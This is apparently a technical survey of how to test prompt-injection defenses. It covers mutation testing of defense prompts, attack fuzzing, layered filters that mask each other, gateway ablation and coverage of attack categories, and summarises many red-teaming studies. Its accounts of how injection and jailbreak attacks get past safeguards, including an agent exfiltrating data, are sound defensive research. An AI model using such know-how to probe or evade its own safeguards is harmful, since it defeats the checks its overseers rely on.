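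*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) applies the method to a program that checks whether a bundle of evidence supports the numbers claimed for it. The program had 112 statements that could refuse a bundle. Hill deleted them one at a time, and every test still passed after 75 of the deletions, so the tests caught 33%. Hill had made sixteen tampered bundles to prove that the program could refuse, but they caught only 10 of the deletions.

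Hill then compared two ways to improve the tests. Fixing four defects that Hill had found by hand, and adding tests for them, moved the score from 37 of 112 to 39 of 119. None of the gain came from the original 112 statements. Writing a test for each surviving refusal raised the score to 112 of 119, but that gain was partly guaranteed because the new tests targeted exactly what the score counts. The first result suggests that teams that only add a test after each incident may have suites that stay weak everywhere else. These figures come from one author's study of one self-written system, so they may not hold elsewhere.

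Hill's measuring tools reported success seven times when they had measured nothing, once with a perfect score. A team can guard against this with two control runs. The suite should pass an unchanged copy of the application and fail a copy with the whole defense deleted.

### Operators for prompts

To transfer the method, treat the defense as the program and the stored attacks as its tests. A mutation operator is a rule for making one kind of change. These operators imitate changes that happen in ordinary maintenance:

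| Operator | Ordinary change that it imitates |
|---|---|
| **Delete a clause** | A colleague shortens the prompt to save tokens |
| **Soften "never" to "avoid"** | An editor makes the tone friendlier |
| **Move the warning** | A new template puts the retrieved text last |
| **Remove the delimiters** | A text-cleaning function strips unusual symbols |
| **Swap the model** | The provider retires a snapshot |

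All five can weaken the defense, and the suite should detect it when they do. Other mutants keep the meaning, for example by replacing "disregard" with "ignore" or splitting a long sentence in two. A sound defense should hold under these changes, and the ASR should stay the same. If the ASR rises, the suite has revealed a fragile defense. That finding is useful, but it shouldn't count toward the same score, because then a suite would score high when the application's defense broke at every synonym.

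The team has to sort the mutants into these two groups before seeing any results. Moving the warning is a borderline case because the wording stays the same but its position changes. A team that placed the warning last on purpose should count the move as weakening. Swapping the model is also unusual because it changes both the model's own resistance and its response to the warning. A kill then shows that the suite can detect a change of model, but gives no evidence about any particular clause.

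Mutation testing is easy to confuse with fuzzing, which changes a program's inputs but not the program. *PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to expand, shorten, combine, rephrase and imitate existing injection attacks, then tried the results against fixed defenses and concentrated on the most successful attacks. Within two hours, its attacks reached seventh place among more than 4,000 accounts in a public contest. Yu and colleagues also use the word "mutants", but for altered attacks rather than altered defenses, and a mutant that succeeds reveals a hole in the defense. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly uses seven operators to alter test prompts.

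Mutation testing and fuzzing work well together. If a weakened defense passes every test in the suite, a fuzzer can search for the missing test, which is an attack that succeeds against the weakened version but fails against the original.

### Two earlier applications to prompts

*MILE* applies mutation testing to in-context learning, in which a prompt teaches a model a task through worked examples. Wei and colleagues used prompts with 20 examples for five text-classification tasks and three small open models. Three of their mutation operators change a single example by giving it a wrong label, giving it a label that doesn't belong to the task, or cutting its text short. The other three shuffle the examples, insert an example from another dataset, or repeat one.

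There are two mutation scores, both calculated using only test cases that the model classifies correctly with the original prompt. The standard score is the share of mutants killed, meaning that the model misclassifies at least one case. The group-wise score counts how many of the six kinds of mutant each test case kills and averages the counts, so it is higher when cases respond to several kinds of fault. An injection suite could use the same method to find attacks whose results depend on more than one part of the defense.

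Wei and colleagues checked the scores by comparing test sets drawn evenly from all classes with lopsided ones, and found that the scores correlated strongly with how evenly a set covered the classes. This is some evidence that the scores reflect a test set's variety, but not that they predict whether it will find real faults. Some of the models could barely perform the tasks. Falcon classified 27.6% of news articles correctly, while guessing among the four categories would give about 25% if the categories are equally common. Many of its "correct" cases were therefore probably lucky guesses that almost any edit could overturn.

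Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, goes further by mutating the instructions of agents that use tools. A model receives a description of a fault, such as allowing an action without an identity check, and rewrites the prompt to produce it without seeing the tests. A separate test, called an activation probe, checks whether the agent's behavior has changed. If five attempts fail to produce a change, Rehan drops the mutant from the score. Across four agents, 87% of the intended faults took effect, and the suites killed 86 to 100% of the resulting mutants.

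The probe is a good idea for injection suites because it keeps harmless edits from counting against the suite. But if the probe attack is weak, a seriously weakened prompt may look unchanged and be wrongly excluded from the score.

A more basic problem is that both frameworks can count a mutant as killed by chance. In *MILE*, a single misclassified case kills a mutant, and in Rehan's framework a single failed test does. In a suite with many tests, one can easily fail by chance even when the prompt is unchanged. Rehan recommends running each test 10 to 50 times in live use but did not do this in the evaluation.

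### Kills when outputs vary

AgentAssay, the framework for regression testing of agents, addresses this problem directly. Bhardwaj defines twelve operators in four groups:

- **Prompt:** replace a word with a synonym, reorder the instructions, add irrelevant text, or drop an instruction.
- **Tools:** remove a tool, reorder the list of tools, or put misleading information in a tool's description.
- **Model:** switch to a comparable model or to an older or weaker one.
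- **Context:** cut the input short, add irrelevant documents, or reorder its parts.

Some of these affect prompt-level defenses in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, truncating a long input can remove a reminder the developer placed after the retrieved text.

A suite kills a mutant if, in at least one test scenario, the verdict changes, the pass rates differ by a statistically significant amount that meets a set minimum, or the distribution of outputs or of some feature of the runs differs significantly.

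Only the pass-rate condition suits an injection suite. AgentAssay has three verdicts, including "inconclusive", so a version's verdict can change by chance. With a ceiling of 5% on the ASR and 200 attacks, a version passes if at most three attacks succeed. A version with a true ASR of 2% passes about 43% of the time and is almost always "inconclusive" otherwise. Two batches of runs on that version would therefore get different verdicts about 49% of the time, and a rule that counts a changed verdict as a kill would kill an unchanged copy just as often. Checking several scenarios makes a false kill even more likely.

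The condition on distributions has the opposite weakness, since it can detect real differences that don't matter. A replacement model that writes longer replies would count as killed even if exactly the same attacks failed, so the suite would get credit for detecting a difference in style.

Bhardwaj defines an equivalent mutant as one whose outputs have the same distribution as the original's for every input. Taken literally, this definition would exclude almost no prompt mutants, because changing even one word usually shifts a model's probabilities slightly. The practical rule is to presume a mutant is equivalent if repeated runs on a set of scenarios show no significant difference. If those scenarios come from the suite under test, the rule is circular, because every mutant the suite fails to kill counts as equivalent and is dropped from the score's denominator. The score then approaches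 100% however poor the suite is.

One of the evaluation's experiments was a mutation analysis, but the results cover tokens, cost and response times. They include no mutation scores, so they don't show how the definitions work in practice.

### An invented example with eight mutants

Suppose the cooking site's defense has five parts. A general rule forbids the assistant from following instructions addressed to an AI in a recipe. Another rule allows changes to the shopping list only when the user asks for them. One sentence extends the general rule to reader comments below the recipe, and another extends it to text in other languages. Delimiters surround the retrieved page, and a sentence explains them. The two rules come after the page so the model reads them last.

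The suite contains 300 attacks, each with one attempt. Six succeed against the original, an ASR of 2%. A repeat run gives seven, and deleting the whole defense gives 96, so the attacks are strong enough to show what the defense contributes. The team then runs eight mutants, all of which it expects to be weaker:

| Mutant | Successes in 300 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Switch to a smaller model** | 51 | Killed |
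| **Delete the shopping-list rule** | 34 | Killed |
| **Delete the general rule** | 27 | Killed |
| **Move the two rules before the page** | 24 | Killed |
| **Remove the delimiters** | 22 | Killed |
| **Soften "never" to "avoid"** | 13 | Survives |
| **Delete the sentence on reader comments** | 8 | Survives |
| **Delete the sentence on other languages** | 7 | Survives |

Deleting the general rule raises the number of successful attacks from 6 to 27. By Fisher's exact test, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 times, so the suite kills this mutant. The other four kills also remain significant after Holm's correction for eight comparisons. Deleting the sentence on reader comments raises the number from 6 to 8, and a rise at least that large would occur about 39% of the time even if the deletion had no effect.

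The three survivors need different responses. The softened warning let through 13 attacks, more than twice as many as the original (p ≈ 0.08). The ASR may really have doubled, but 300 attacks are too few to tell, so this mutant's status is undecided for now.

For the two deleted sentences, the team looks at what the suite contains. None of the 300 attacks is in a reader comment, and none is in another language. The suite could not have tested either sentence, so the team writes 60 targeted attacks for each and runs them on the original, on the mutant and with no defense at all:

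| Targeted attacks | Original | Sentence deleted | No defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In reader comments** | 2 of 60 | 19 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| **In other languages** | 3 of 60 | 3 of 60 | 26 of 60 |

The sentence on reader comments helps block injections, but the original suite didn't test its effect. The team adds the 60 new attacks as a separate slice, and the suite now kills this mutant.

The sentence on other languages seems to be inert. The last column shows that the attacks can succeed, but they succeeded three times out of 60 both with and without the sentence. These counts are compatible with a true difference of up to about nine percentage points, so the two versions are only presumed equivalent. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), which mutates one stage of a filter, also accepts a surviving mutant as evidence of a weak benchmark only after ruling out other explanations.

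The original suite killed five of the seven mutants that remain after excluding the one presumed equivalent, a score of 71%. If the softened warning is also equivalent, the score is 5 out of 6, or 83%. Adding the new slice raises these scores to 6 out of 7 (86%) and 6 out of 6 (100%). Reporting both scores for each suite is more honest than choosing one.

These percentages are mainly useful for comparing suites on the same mutants, because they depend on which mutants the team chose. Adding a few crude mutants, such as one that deletes half the defense, would raise the score without improving the suite. The list of surviving mutants is more useful than the score, since the team used it to find attacks the suite was missing.

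The example took 2,700 runs for the original and the eight mutants, before any repeats or targeted attacks. At $5 per run, that would cost $13,500. Bhardwaj proposes reducing the cost by using only the most informative operators and stopping early when a result is clear. Using 30% of the operators and half the runs cuts the cost by 85%.

A team doesn't need to repeat the whole exercise for every release. Repeating it is most useful after a large revision of the suite or a change of model, because a clause that has no effect on one model may matter on the next.

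### What a high score guarantees

Bhardwaj offers a theorem that connects the score to real regressions. Let τ be the mutation score, δ the size of a regression and δ₀ the average effect of a single mutation. Then

P(the suite detects the regression) ≥ τ × (1 − e^(−δ/δ₀)).

If a suite scores 80% and a regression is three times as large as the average mutation, the suite's chance of detecting it is at least 0.8 × (1 − e⁻³), or about 76%.

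The proof treats the regression as a chain of small mutations whose effects add up to at least the whole. A regression of size 3δ₀ therefore contains at least three mutations. The suite kills each with probability at least τ, and the proof assumes these probabilities are independent. With τ = 0.8, the suite misses all three with probability at most 0.2³, or 0.8%. The remaining steps loosen this bound to the formula above.

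Independence matters little. If the suite always caught or missed all three mutations together, it would still catch them 80% of the time, which is better than the guaranteed 76%. The theorem depends entirely on the assumptions that each part of a real regression is as easy to detect as the team's own mutants, and that detecting one part means detecting the whole. Those assumptions are enough to guarantee τ, and the formula never guarantees more than τ.

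Both can fail for a prompt-level defense. A real change isn't drawn at random from the team's list of mutants. If an update made the assistant vulnerable only to attacks in reader comments, the cooking site's original suite would have missed it every time, despite a score of at least 71%. Parts of a change can also cancel out, as when a new model resists more attacks without the warning but follows the warning less reliably. The suite might detect either change alone but show no difference when both occur together.

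Bhardwaj acknowledges that nobody has validated the coupling effect for agents on a large scale. Until someone does, a team can't use the theorem to get a probability for a real release. One way to test the effect would be to collect past edits and updates known to have weakened defenses, and check whether suites with higher mutation scores caught more of them.

### When two layers do the same job

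The proof also assumes that the effects of single mutations add up. An experiment in the appendix of *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) is a clear counterexample. The paper is mainly about a defense that changes a model's internal activations, but the experiment concerns ordinary prompt text.

Russinovich took attacks that had succeeded in LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people tried to hijack an email assistant, and replayed them against gpt-oss-20b, an open model that the contestants had not targeted. The contest's assistant already had two layers of prompt hardening. One was a block in the system prompt that warned against injection. The other was a line in the user's turn that told the model not to follow instructions in the emails. On a sample of 256 replays, the ASR was:

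| | Line in the user's turn kept | Line in the user's turn removed |
|---|---|---|
| **System-prompt block kept** | 7.0% | Near 7.0% |
| **System-prompt block removed** | Near 7.0% | 25.4% |

Russinovich gives no exact rates for the two single-layer runs, so removing either layer alone may have had a small effect. The effect of removing both is about nine times as large as the variation between identical runs.

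The likely explanation is that either layer alone can make the model treat commands in emails as suspect, so when one is removed, the other still has that effect. In a larger set of replays on the same model with both layers in place, the model quoted the attacker's request while declining it in 73% of the failed attacks.

Both mutants would survive a mutation test that deletes one clause at a time. Better attacks would not help much, because deleting one layer while the other remains causes little loss to detect. The team would probably presume both mutants equivalent to the original prompt and exclude them from the score. Someone tidying the prompt could then cite the two separate tests as evidence that each layer was useless, delete both, and more than triple the ASR.

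The score would not show whether the suite could catch that mistake. A suite full of attacks like those in the replay would get the same results from the two single deletions as a suite of weak attacks, but only the first would detect the double deletion.

The remedy is to delete clauses in pairs as well. Testers call a mutant with more than one change a higher-order mutant. A prompt with k clauses has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for the cooking site's five parts but 190 for a prompt with 20. At 300 attacks each, the 10 pairs would take 3,000 runs. To reduce the number of runs, testers can try only pairs that include a clause whose single deletion had no effect, starting with clauses that state similar rules.

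For the cooking site, the sentence on other languages is the obvious candidate, since the general rule may already cover those attacks. Suppose the team reruns the 60 foreign-language attacks, and 9 succeed with only the general rule deleted, but 24 succeed when the language sentence is deleted too. The language sentence, which seemed to do nothing, is then a backup for the general rule and would matter if a new model or a careless edit weakened that rule.

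## Finding out which layer of a stacked defense the suite tests

Many applications put other layers around a prompt-level defense, such as a filter that screens retrieved content before the model reads it, or an output check that inspects a reply or tool call before it takes effect. A suite that attacks the complete application records only whether an attack got past every layer. One layer can fail completely while another keeps the ASR low, as with the two redundant warnings in Russinovich's experiment.

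### How one layer hides another

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured this masking by jailbreaking Vicuna-7B, a small open model. Their stack had seven layers, including a system prompt that encourages refusals and a guard model that classifies prompts and replies. An automated attacker beat the full stack on 2.3% of harmful requests, the guard model alone on 3.0%, and the other six layers together on 57.3%.

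They also replayed 800 attack prompts against each layer separately. The attack success rate was 71.3% with the refusal prompt and 73.5% with no defense, while the guard model blocked 786 of the 800. If a team deleted the refusal prompt, a suite run against the full stack would probably show no change.

One layer can also disable another. In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 defenses on AgentDojo tasks, alone and in combination. One defense, a cleaner that deletes command-like text from tool results, also deleted prompt-level defenses. In a travel task, 8 of 26 tool results reached the model without intact delimiters, and in a banking task, all 13 tool results lost the sandwich reminder. In one stack, putting the delimiters back after cleaning lowered the ASR from 3.3% to zero. A test program should therefore save the prompt exactly as the model receives it and check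 that the defense text is still there.

### A gateway with four tiers

*Deletion Is Not Substitution*, by Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, examines how to measure what one stage adds to a layered defense. It studies BARBICAN, a gateway from their own research group that screens the traffic between a model and its tools. The first tier looks for known attack patterns, the second scores how closely a text resembles known attacks, and the third sets two thresholds on that score. Texts that score between the thresholds go to the fourth tier, a neural classifier called the arbitrator. The gateway is fail-closed, meaning it blocks whatever it can't resolve.

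The test set has 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. The complete gateway blocks 80.7% of the attacks and 4.2% of the harmless prompts. It sends 7,453 prompts to the arbitrator, and 96.8% of those are attacks.

The study compares four operations that researchers all call ablation. Deletion switches a stage off. Substitution leaves the stage in place but overwrites its verdict with a constant, either always "malicious" or always "benign". Repair corrects a fault in the stage, and transplant replaces its classifier with a different, independently tested one. Applied to the arbitrator, they gave very different results:

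| Operation | Changed decisions |
|---|---|
| **Deletion, prompts treated as allowed** | 674 |
| **Deletion, prompts left unresolved** | 135 |
| **Deletion, gateway's own fallback** | 12 |
| **Verdict always "malicious"** | 12 |
| **Verdict always "benign"** | 140 |
| **Repair** | 55 |
| **Transplant** | 16 |

The three deletion figures differ because each handles the arbitrator's 7,453 prompts differently once the arbitrator is switched off. If the gateway treats them as allowed, a later check blocks 6,767 and lets 686 through. The complete gateway also let 12 of those 686 through, so 674 decisions change. If the gateway leaves the prompts unresolved, it blocks most of them and 135 decisions change. The gateway's own fallback for an unavailable arbitrator treats them all as malicious, which changes 12 decisions.

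Substituting a constant verdict is less ambiguous. If the verdict is always "malicious", the gateway blocks the 12 prompts that the arbitrator had let through. All 12 were attacks, so the constant did better than the classifier. If the verdict is always "benign", another 140 prompts get through, all of them attacks. The gateway's decision therefore differs between the two constants on 152 prompts.

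### Why the arbitrator can change only 152 decisions

Of the prompts that reach the arbitrator, the gateway releases only those that get a "benign" verdict and that a separate release rule also permits. It blocks the rest. The verdict therefore affects the outcome only for prompts that reach the arbitrator and that the release rule would permit. Setting every verdict to "benign" shows which ones those are.

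This argument holds only if the release rule depends solely on whether the verdict is "malicious" or "benign", and if one prompt's outcome doesn't affect how later prompts are handled. BARBICAN has one rule that depends on earlier behavior, but it changed at most one decision in the arbitrator runs.

A classifier can outperform one that labels every prompt "malicious" only by letting harmless prompts through. None of the 152 prompts was harmless, so even a perfect classifier would have done no better.

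Repair and transplant gave results consistent with this limit. The arbitrator had been running with a faulty tokenizer setting. With the setting fixed, the classifier scored a random attack above a random harmless prompt 86% of the time, up from 39%, but the share of attacks the gateway blocked fell slightly, from 80.7% to 80.3%. The repaired classifier labeled prompts benign about twice as often. Because nearly everything it received was an attack, most of those labels were wrong, and 53 attacks got through instead of 12.

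For the transplant, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş used Prompt Guard 2, a much stronger public classifier. It correctly classified 202 prompts as harmless, but the gateway released none of them. In the second tier, which helps route prompts, the same classifier changed 1,015 decisions and improved both the detection rate and the false-positive rate.

Deletion does not always mislead this badly. In a simulated gateway made of public classifiers, about half the prompts reaching the arbitrator were attacks, and the release rule covered more than half of them. There, deletion and substitution had effects of similar size, and the arbitrator clearly beat both constants. But published evaluations rarely give readers enough information to tell which situation applies. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* reviews 19 layered defenses. Sixteen of their evaluations measure contributions by removing or isolating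 components, only one states what happens to a removed stage's inputs, and none substitutes a constant.

### Constant verdicts as mutants

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş treat a stage that always gives the same verdict as a mutant and the benchmark as its test suite. They also test a mutant that gives random verdicts at the stage's usual rate and one that shuffles the stage's real verdicts among the prompts. A mutant counts as killed if McNemar's test gives p < 0.05.

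On BARBICAN, the benchmark kills the "always malicious" mutant with p = 0.0005, because all 12 changes are improvements. If we counted this as a kill without checking the direction of the changes, it would look like evidence that the arbitrator is useful.

A surviving mutant can mean that the stage has too few releasable prompts to affect accuracy, which makes the mutant nearly equivalent to the original. It can also mean that the stage is no better than chance. A survivor points to a weak benchmark only when many harmless prompts are releasable and the stage can tell them from attacks.

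### An automatic gate

The study turns these comparisons into a gate, an automatic check that can stop a release. The gate runs the benchmark twice, once with the real stage and once with every verdict set to "benign". It can calculate the "always malicious" results from the first run by counting everything that reached the stage as blocked.

The gate flags the real stage unless it does significantly better than both constants (p < 0.025 for each comparison). If at least 25 harmless prompts are releasable, the gate also compares the stage with random mutants, and flags it if fewer than 95% of the mutants do significantly worse or more than 5% do significantly better. Any flag fails the build unless the team has declared the stage redundant.

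Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested the gate on the simulated gateway by planting four faults in each of 42 configurations. They compared it with a regression check on the whole system's decisions and with a monitor of the arbitrator's ability to separate attacks from harmless prompts:

| Planted fault | Gate | Regression check | Classifier monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier's ranking reversed** | 31 | 31 | 36 |
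| **Ranking mostly replaced by noise** | 29 | 32 | 36 |
| **Release rule never releases anything** | 42 | 20 | 0 |
| **Threshold moved** | 8 | 15 | 0 |

*Detections out of 42.*

The gate was the only check that always found the closed release rule. The classifier was unchanged, so its monitor had nothing to detect. One of the simpler checks did better than the gate on the other faults.

The gate raised no false alarms on the 17 healthy arbitrators that beat both constants, but these arbitrators pass the comparisons with constants by definition, so only the random mutants could have caused one. Even if the 17 cases were independent, zero alarms would be compatible with a true rate of up to 16%, and the cases share many prompts. The gate also flagged the other 25 healthy arbitrators. The study doesn't count those as false alarms because a constant did about as well or better, but a team using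 the gate would still have to deal with the failed builds.

The gate also flagged all six versions of BARBICAN from its development history. In the early versions, a memory of known attacks contained entries from the test set, and the arbitrator could release 3,309 harmless prompts. Removing those entries lowered the false-positive rate from 64.5% to 4.2%, but it also made the arbitrator useless by leaving it with no harmless prompts to release.

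### What carries over to prompts

A prompt-level defense such as a warning influences how the model responds to everything in the prompt, but it produces no separate verdict that the application could record or overwrite. A team can delete, reword or replace the warning, but can't set it to "always benign", so the gate can't test it directly. BARBICAN also gives nearly identical results on every run, while a language model does not.

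A layer's position still limits how many attacks can test it. A warning can change the outcome only for attacks that the input filter lets through and the output check wouldn't stop. If the other layers stop 290 of 300 stored attacks whatever the model does, at most 10 can reveal a change in the warning.

Filters and output checks return verdicts, so a team can replace the real verdict with "allow". This is safer than removing the filter from the code, since removal may also change how the application routes or formats the text. A rate limit also counts as an outer layer. Rate limiting made Maiorano's servers appear to block nearly every attack.

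### Running the suite with outer layers off

The practical test is to run the suite once with every layer working and once with all the outer layers set to "allow". Suppose the invented cooking site adds an input filter and a check on shopping-list changes. A colleague then shortens the warning, and the team runs its 300 attacks:

| | Original warning | Shortened warning | No prompt-level defense |
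|---|---|---|---|
| **Outer layers on** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Outer layers off** | 6 | 71 | 96 |

*Successful attacks out of 300, one attempt each.*

With the outer layers on, a rise from 1 to 3 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.31). Even deleting the whole prompt-level defense would raise the count only to 4 (p ≈ 0.19), so the team can't use this run to distinguish a working warning from a missing one. With the outer layers off, the damage to the warning is obvious. The top row is still the better estimate of what these attacks would do to users, but the team needs both measurements because if it later loosens the input filter, the site will depend on a warning that hardly works.

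Sometimes one set of runs is enough. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode" that evaluates content without blocking it. The team can log each verdict, let the attack continue, and work out afterwards which successful attacks the filter would have prevented.

In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) did something similar with an output check. They combined delimiters and a safety reminder with a second call in which the model reviewed its own reply. Whenever the review suppressed a reply, they saved the original and scored that too. On 300 fixed jailbreak prompts, the ASR for Qwen2.5-7B was 9.7% with both layers and 18.3% with the prompt-level defense alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding rates were 4.0% and 6.0%.

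This shortcut works when a layer only accepts or rejects a finished reply. A filter that rewrites text changes the model's input, and a check that blocks one tool call changes what an agent does next, so those layers need separate runs. These runs need dummy accounts and tools because attacks that normally fail may succeed.

Prompt-level defenses can prove weak when tested on their own. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports that attacks on a very small Qwen model succeeded in 20 of 144 trials without a guardrail in the prompt and 18 of 144 with one. In *Silent Egress* (2026), an agent with a hardened system prompt still tried to send data to the attacker in 66.7% of 30 runs. Neither result is strong evidence about current large models, but a strong outer filter could have hidden either one.

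Two settings are enough to expose a weak prompt-level defense, but not to show how all the layers interact. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) tested every combination of three layers. The ASR was 38.6% with the best single layer, 22.4% with the best pair and 11.3% with all three. Adding a layer changed the next layer's false-positive rate, which testing each layer alone would have missed. Three layers have eight on-off combinations and six have 64, so a team with a long stack will usually test them all only for a major redesign.

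## Coverage criteria: what a suite of attacks leaves untested

The invented cooking site's suite had 300 attacks, but none was in a reader comment, and the team noticed only when a mutant survived. The team could have found this gap without running any tests, by listing the places where an attacker can leave text and checking which ones the attacks use. A coverage criterion defines the list of things a suite should exercise, such as every place where an attacker can leave text. Coverage is the share of that list that the suite does exercise.

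### Why a prompt has no lines to count

In ordinary software, testers usually count the lines and branches that their tests run. Suppose the site's function for converting ounces to grams has four lines. It checks whether the recipe gives an amount, returns "to taste" if it doesn't, and otherwise multiplies and rounds. The test with 8 ounces runs three of the four lines, so line coverage is 75%. It takes one of the two branches, so branch coverage is 50%. A second test with no amount brings both figures to 100%.

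Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, because a line that never ran is certainly untested, while running a line doesn't show that it is correct. For example, the mutant that multiplies by 28.4 instead of 28.35 passes both tests.

Line coverage would be useless for a prompt because the model processes every sentence of a warning on every call, so one test would bring coverage to 100%. The sentence on reader comments was in the prompt for all 300 attacks, but none of them tested it. Branch coverage wouldn't work either. A rule such as "change the shopping list only when the user asks" describes a decision, but there is no known step inside the model where a tool could record which way the decision went. Testers therefore have to count something other than lines or branches.

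### Coverage and the size of a suite

A coverage measure is useful for grading suites if suites with higher coverage find more faults. In ordinary software they usually do, but they also tend to contain more tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, separated the effect of coverage from that of suite size by generating 31,000 suites for five large Java programs, with mutants as the faults. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and faults found was low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage predicted the number of faults found no better than simple ones. They recommended using coverage to find untested code, but not as a target.

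Other researchers disagreed with parts of this. *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2014) studied hundreds of open-source projects and found that line coverage was a useful predictor of how many mutants a project's tests killed. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) questioned holding suite size fixed. Programmers add tests because they see uncovered code, so a larger suite is part of how coverage helps, and holding size fixed removes some of that benefit.

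Every run of an injection suite costs money, so it matters whether attacks chosen to raise coverage find more weaknesses than the same number chosen at random. Few of the studies below make that comparison.

### Rules in the prompt

Testers can measure coverage of a prompt by the rules it states instead of by lines of code. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to extract these rules and write tests for each one. The tool also negates each rule and writes tests from the negated version, to provoke violations. In the paper's running example, the prompt tells the model to label a word's part of speech and return only the label. GPT-3.5 often broke that rule by putting "Output:" in front of the label.

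Rule coverage is the share of extracted rules that have at least one test. Calculating it requires only the prompt, and running the tests requires only ordinary access to the model. The cooking site's defense states four rules: the general rule and the rules on shopping lists, reader comments and other languages. The original 300 attacks tested the first two, so rule coverage was 50%. Adding the two sets of 60 targeted attacks raised it to 100%. Even with full coverage, only the mutation test showed that the rule on other languages had no measurable effect.

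On 22 prompts and four models, the tests from *PromptPex* produced more rule-breaking outputs than those from a carefully built baseline generator. This is evidence that writing tests from rules helps, but it does not show that suites covering more rules find more faults. The prompts were also ordinary software components, with no attacker. If the model that extracts the rules misses one, that rule is left off the list and coverage can still be 100%. Developers can edit the list, and should do so for a security prompt.

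A rule can also come from documentation. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* presents LEST, a framework that treats safety claims in a developer's system card as rules to test. Its software picked 178 candidate statements from the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and three researchers judged 56 of them to be safety claims. Of these, 29 could be tested by sending prompts. Most of the others concerned internal behavior or evaluations that outsiders can't repeat.

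The researchers then compared the 29 testable claims with 97 harmful requests from a public benchmark. They counted a claim as covered if at least two researchers agreed that some request tested what the claim asserted, not just that it was about the same topic. The benchmark covered 17 claims, which is 59% of the testable ones but only 30% of all 56. Both percentages are correct, so a coverage figure needs to include its denominator.

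LEST then reworded the requests and found that a single prompt gives weak coverage. Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests. Among 1,836 reworded versions, automated judges flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original but complied with the new wording. People confirmed only 19 of these. Nine of the covered claims could be disproved by a failure to refuse, and the 19 cases contradicted six of them. The suite already covered each of those six with an original request, which the model had refused. The claims concern harmful requests, not injection, but a rule in an injection defense could likewise withstand the one attack that tests it and still be easy to break.

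### Attack categories

A team can measure coverage by what attackers do instead of by the rules a defense is supposed to enforce. It sorts attacker techniques into categories and counts how many its attacks represent. This requires no access to the model, since someone can label the attacks by reading them.

The taxonomy behind the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark sorts attacks by mechanism, the method used to try to get past a safeguard, such as role-play. Maple and colleagues keep the mechanism separate from the hazard, the kind of harmful content requested, such as a privacy violation. Any mechanism can serve any hazard, so a suite that covers every hazard could still contain only one mechanism. Version 1.0 has 12 attacks and 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. It is meant to represent each category of mechanism, not every variant within it.

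The results give some reason to think that it matters which categories a suite covers. Across eight open-weight models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% with the plain requests to 18.65% with the attacks. Two categories had the highest average success rates: role-play and templates, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format. A suite without them would have made the models look more resistant. Similarly, a suite without persuasion would have missed most of the increase that Franco's attacks produced on Fable 5.1. But neither study compared a suite with many categories to one of the same size with few.

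A suite can also contain an attack that ends up testing nothing. Maple and colleagues, for example, couldn't score one attack in the category of content framing and deception. Coverage should therefore include only attacks that produced usable results.

The benchmark leaves out tool-using agents and multi-turn conversations, both of which an injection suite needs to cover. The suite also has to record where the injected text arrives. Isbarov and colleagues found that identical attacks always worked in a configuration file and never in the description of a proposed change. A suite that classified attacks only by mechanism would miss this difference.

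### Combinations

Suppose the cooking site classifies attacks by 5 channels (recipe text, reader comments, image captions, page metadata and linked pages), 8 techniques, 4 languages and 6 attacker goals. This grid has 5 × 8 × 4 × 6 = 960 cells. One attack in every cell would give complete coverage, but at $5 per run a single pass would cost $4,800.

Pairwise testing requires only that every pair of values from two different dimensions appear in at least one test. The six ways to choose two dimensions give 40 + 20 + 30 + 32 + 48 + 24 = 194 pairs. Each attack has a channel, a technique, a language and a goal, so it covers six pairs. For example, a Spanish role-play attack in a reader comment that tries to change the shopping list covers Spanish with role-play, role-play with comments, and four others.

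The minimum suite size depends on the two largest dimensions. Eight techniques and six goals make 48 pairs, and each attack covers only one, so the suite needs at least 48 attacks. In this grid, 48 are enough if the team arranges the channels and languages carefully. Pair coverage is then 100%, although the suite tests only 5% of the cells.

The 48-attack suite can still miss a weakness that appears only when three specific values occur together. Channel, technique and language have 160 possible combinations, and 48 attacks can cover at most 48 of them, or 30%. Covering every three-value combination in the grid would take at least 8 × 6 × 5 = 240 attacks.

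Ordinary software testing has a good reason to accept this gap. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) found that failures in several kinds of software came from combinations of relatively few conditions. Whether prompt injection behaves the same way is unknown. A language model has no explicit conditions that must all be true, and an attack that works in one cell may succeed on only some runs.

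Forty-eight attacks are also too few for reliable statistics, with only about ten per channel. The grid is better for choosing attacks than for deciding how many to run. If the team needs about 407 attacks to detect a rise in ASR from 2% to 6%, it can put each in a different cell, which is probably enough to include every triple. The team should first remove impossible cells, such as white-on-white text in page metadata, which isn't displayed. Otherwise, coverage can't reach 100%.

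### What the agent does

The criteria so far describe the inputs. AgentAssay instead measures what the agent did during the tests. Bhardwaj defines five measures, each between 0 and 1:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| **Tool** | Tools the agent used, out of all it has |
| **Path** | Distinct sequences of actions and tools, out of an estimated total |
| **State** | Distinct situations reached, on a scale with diminishing returns |
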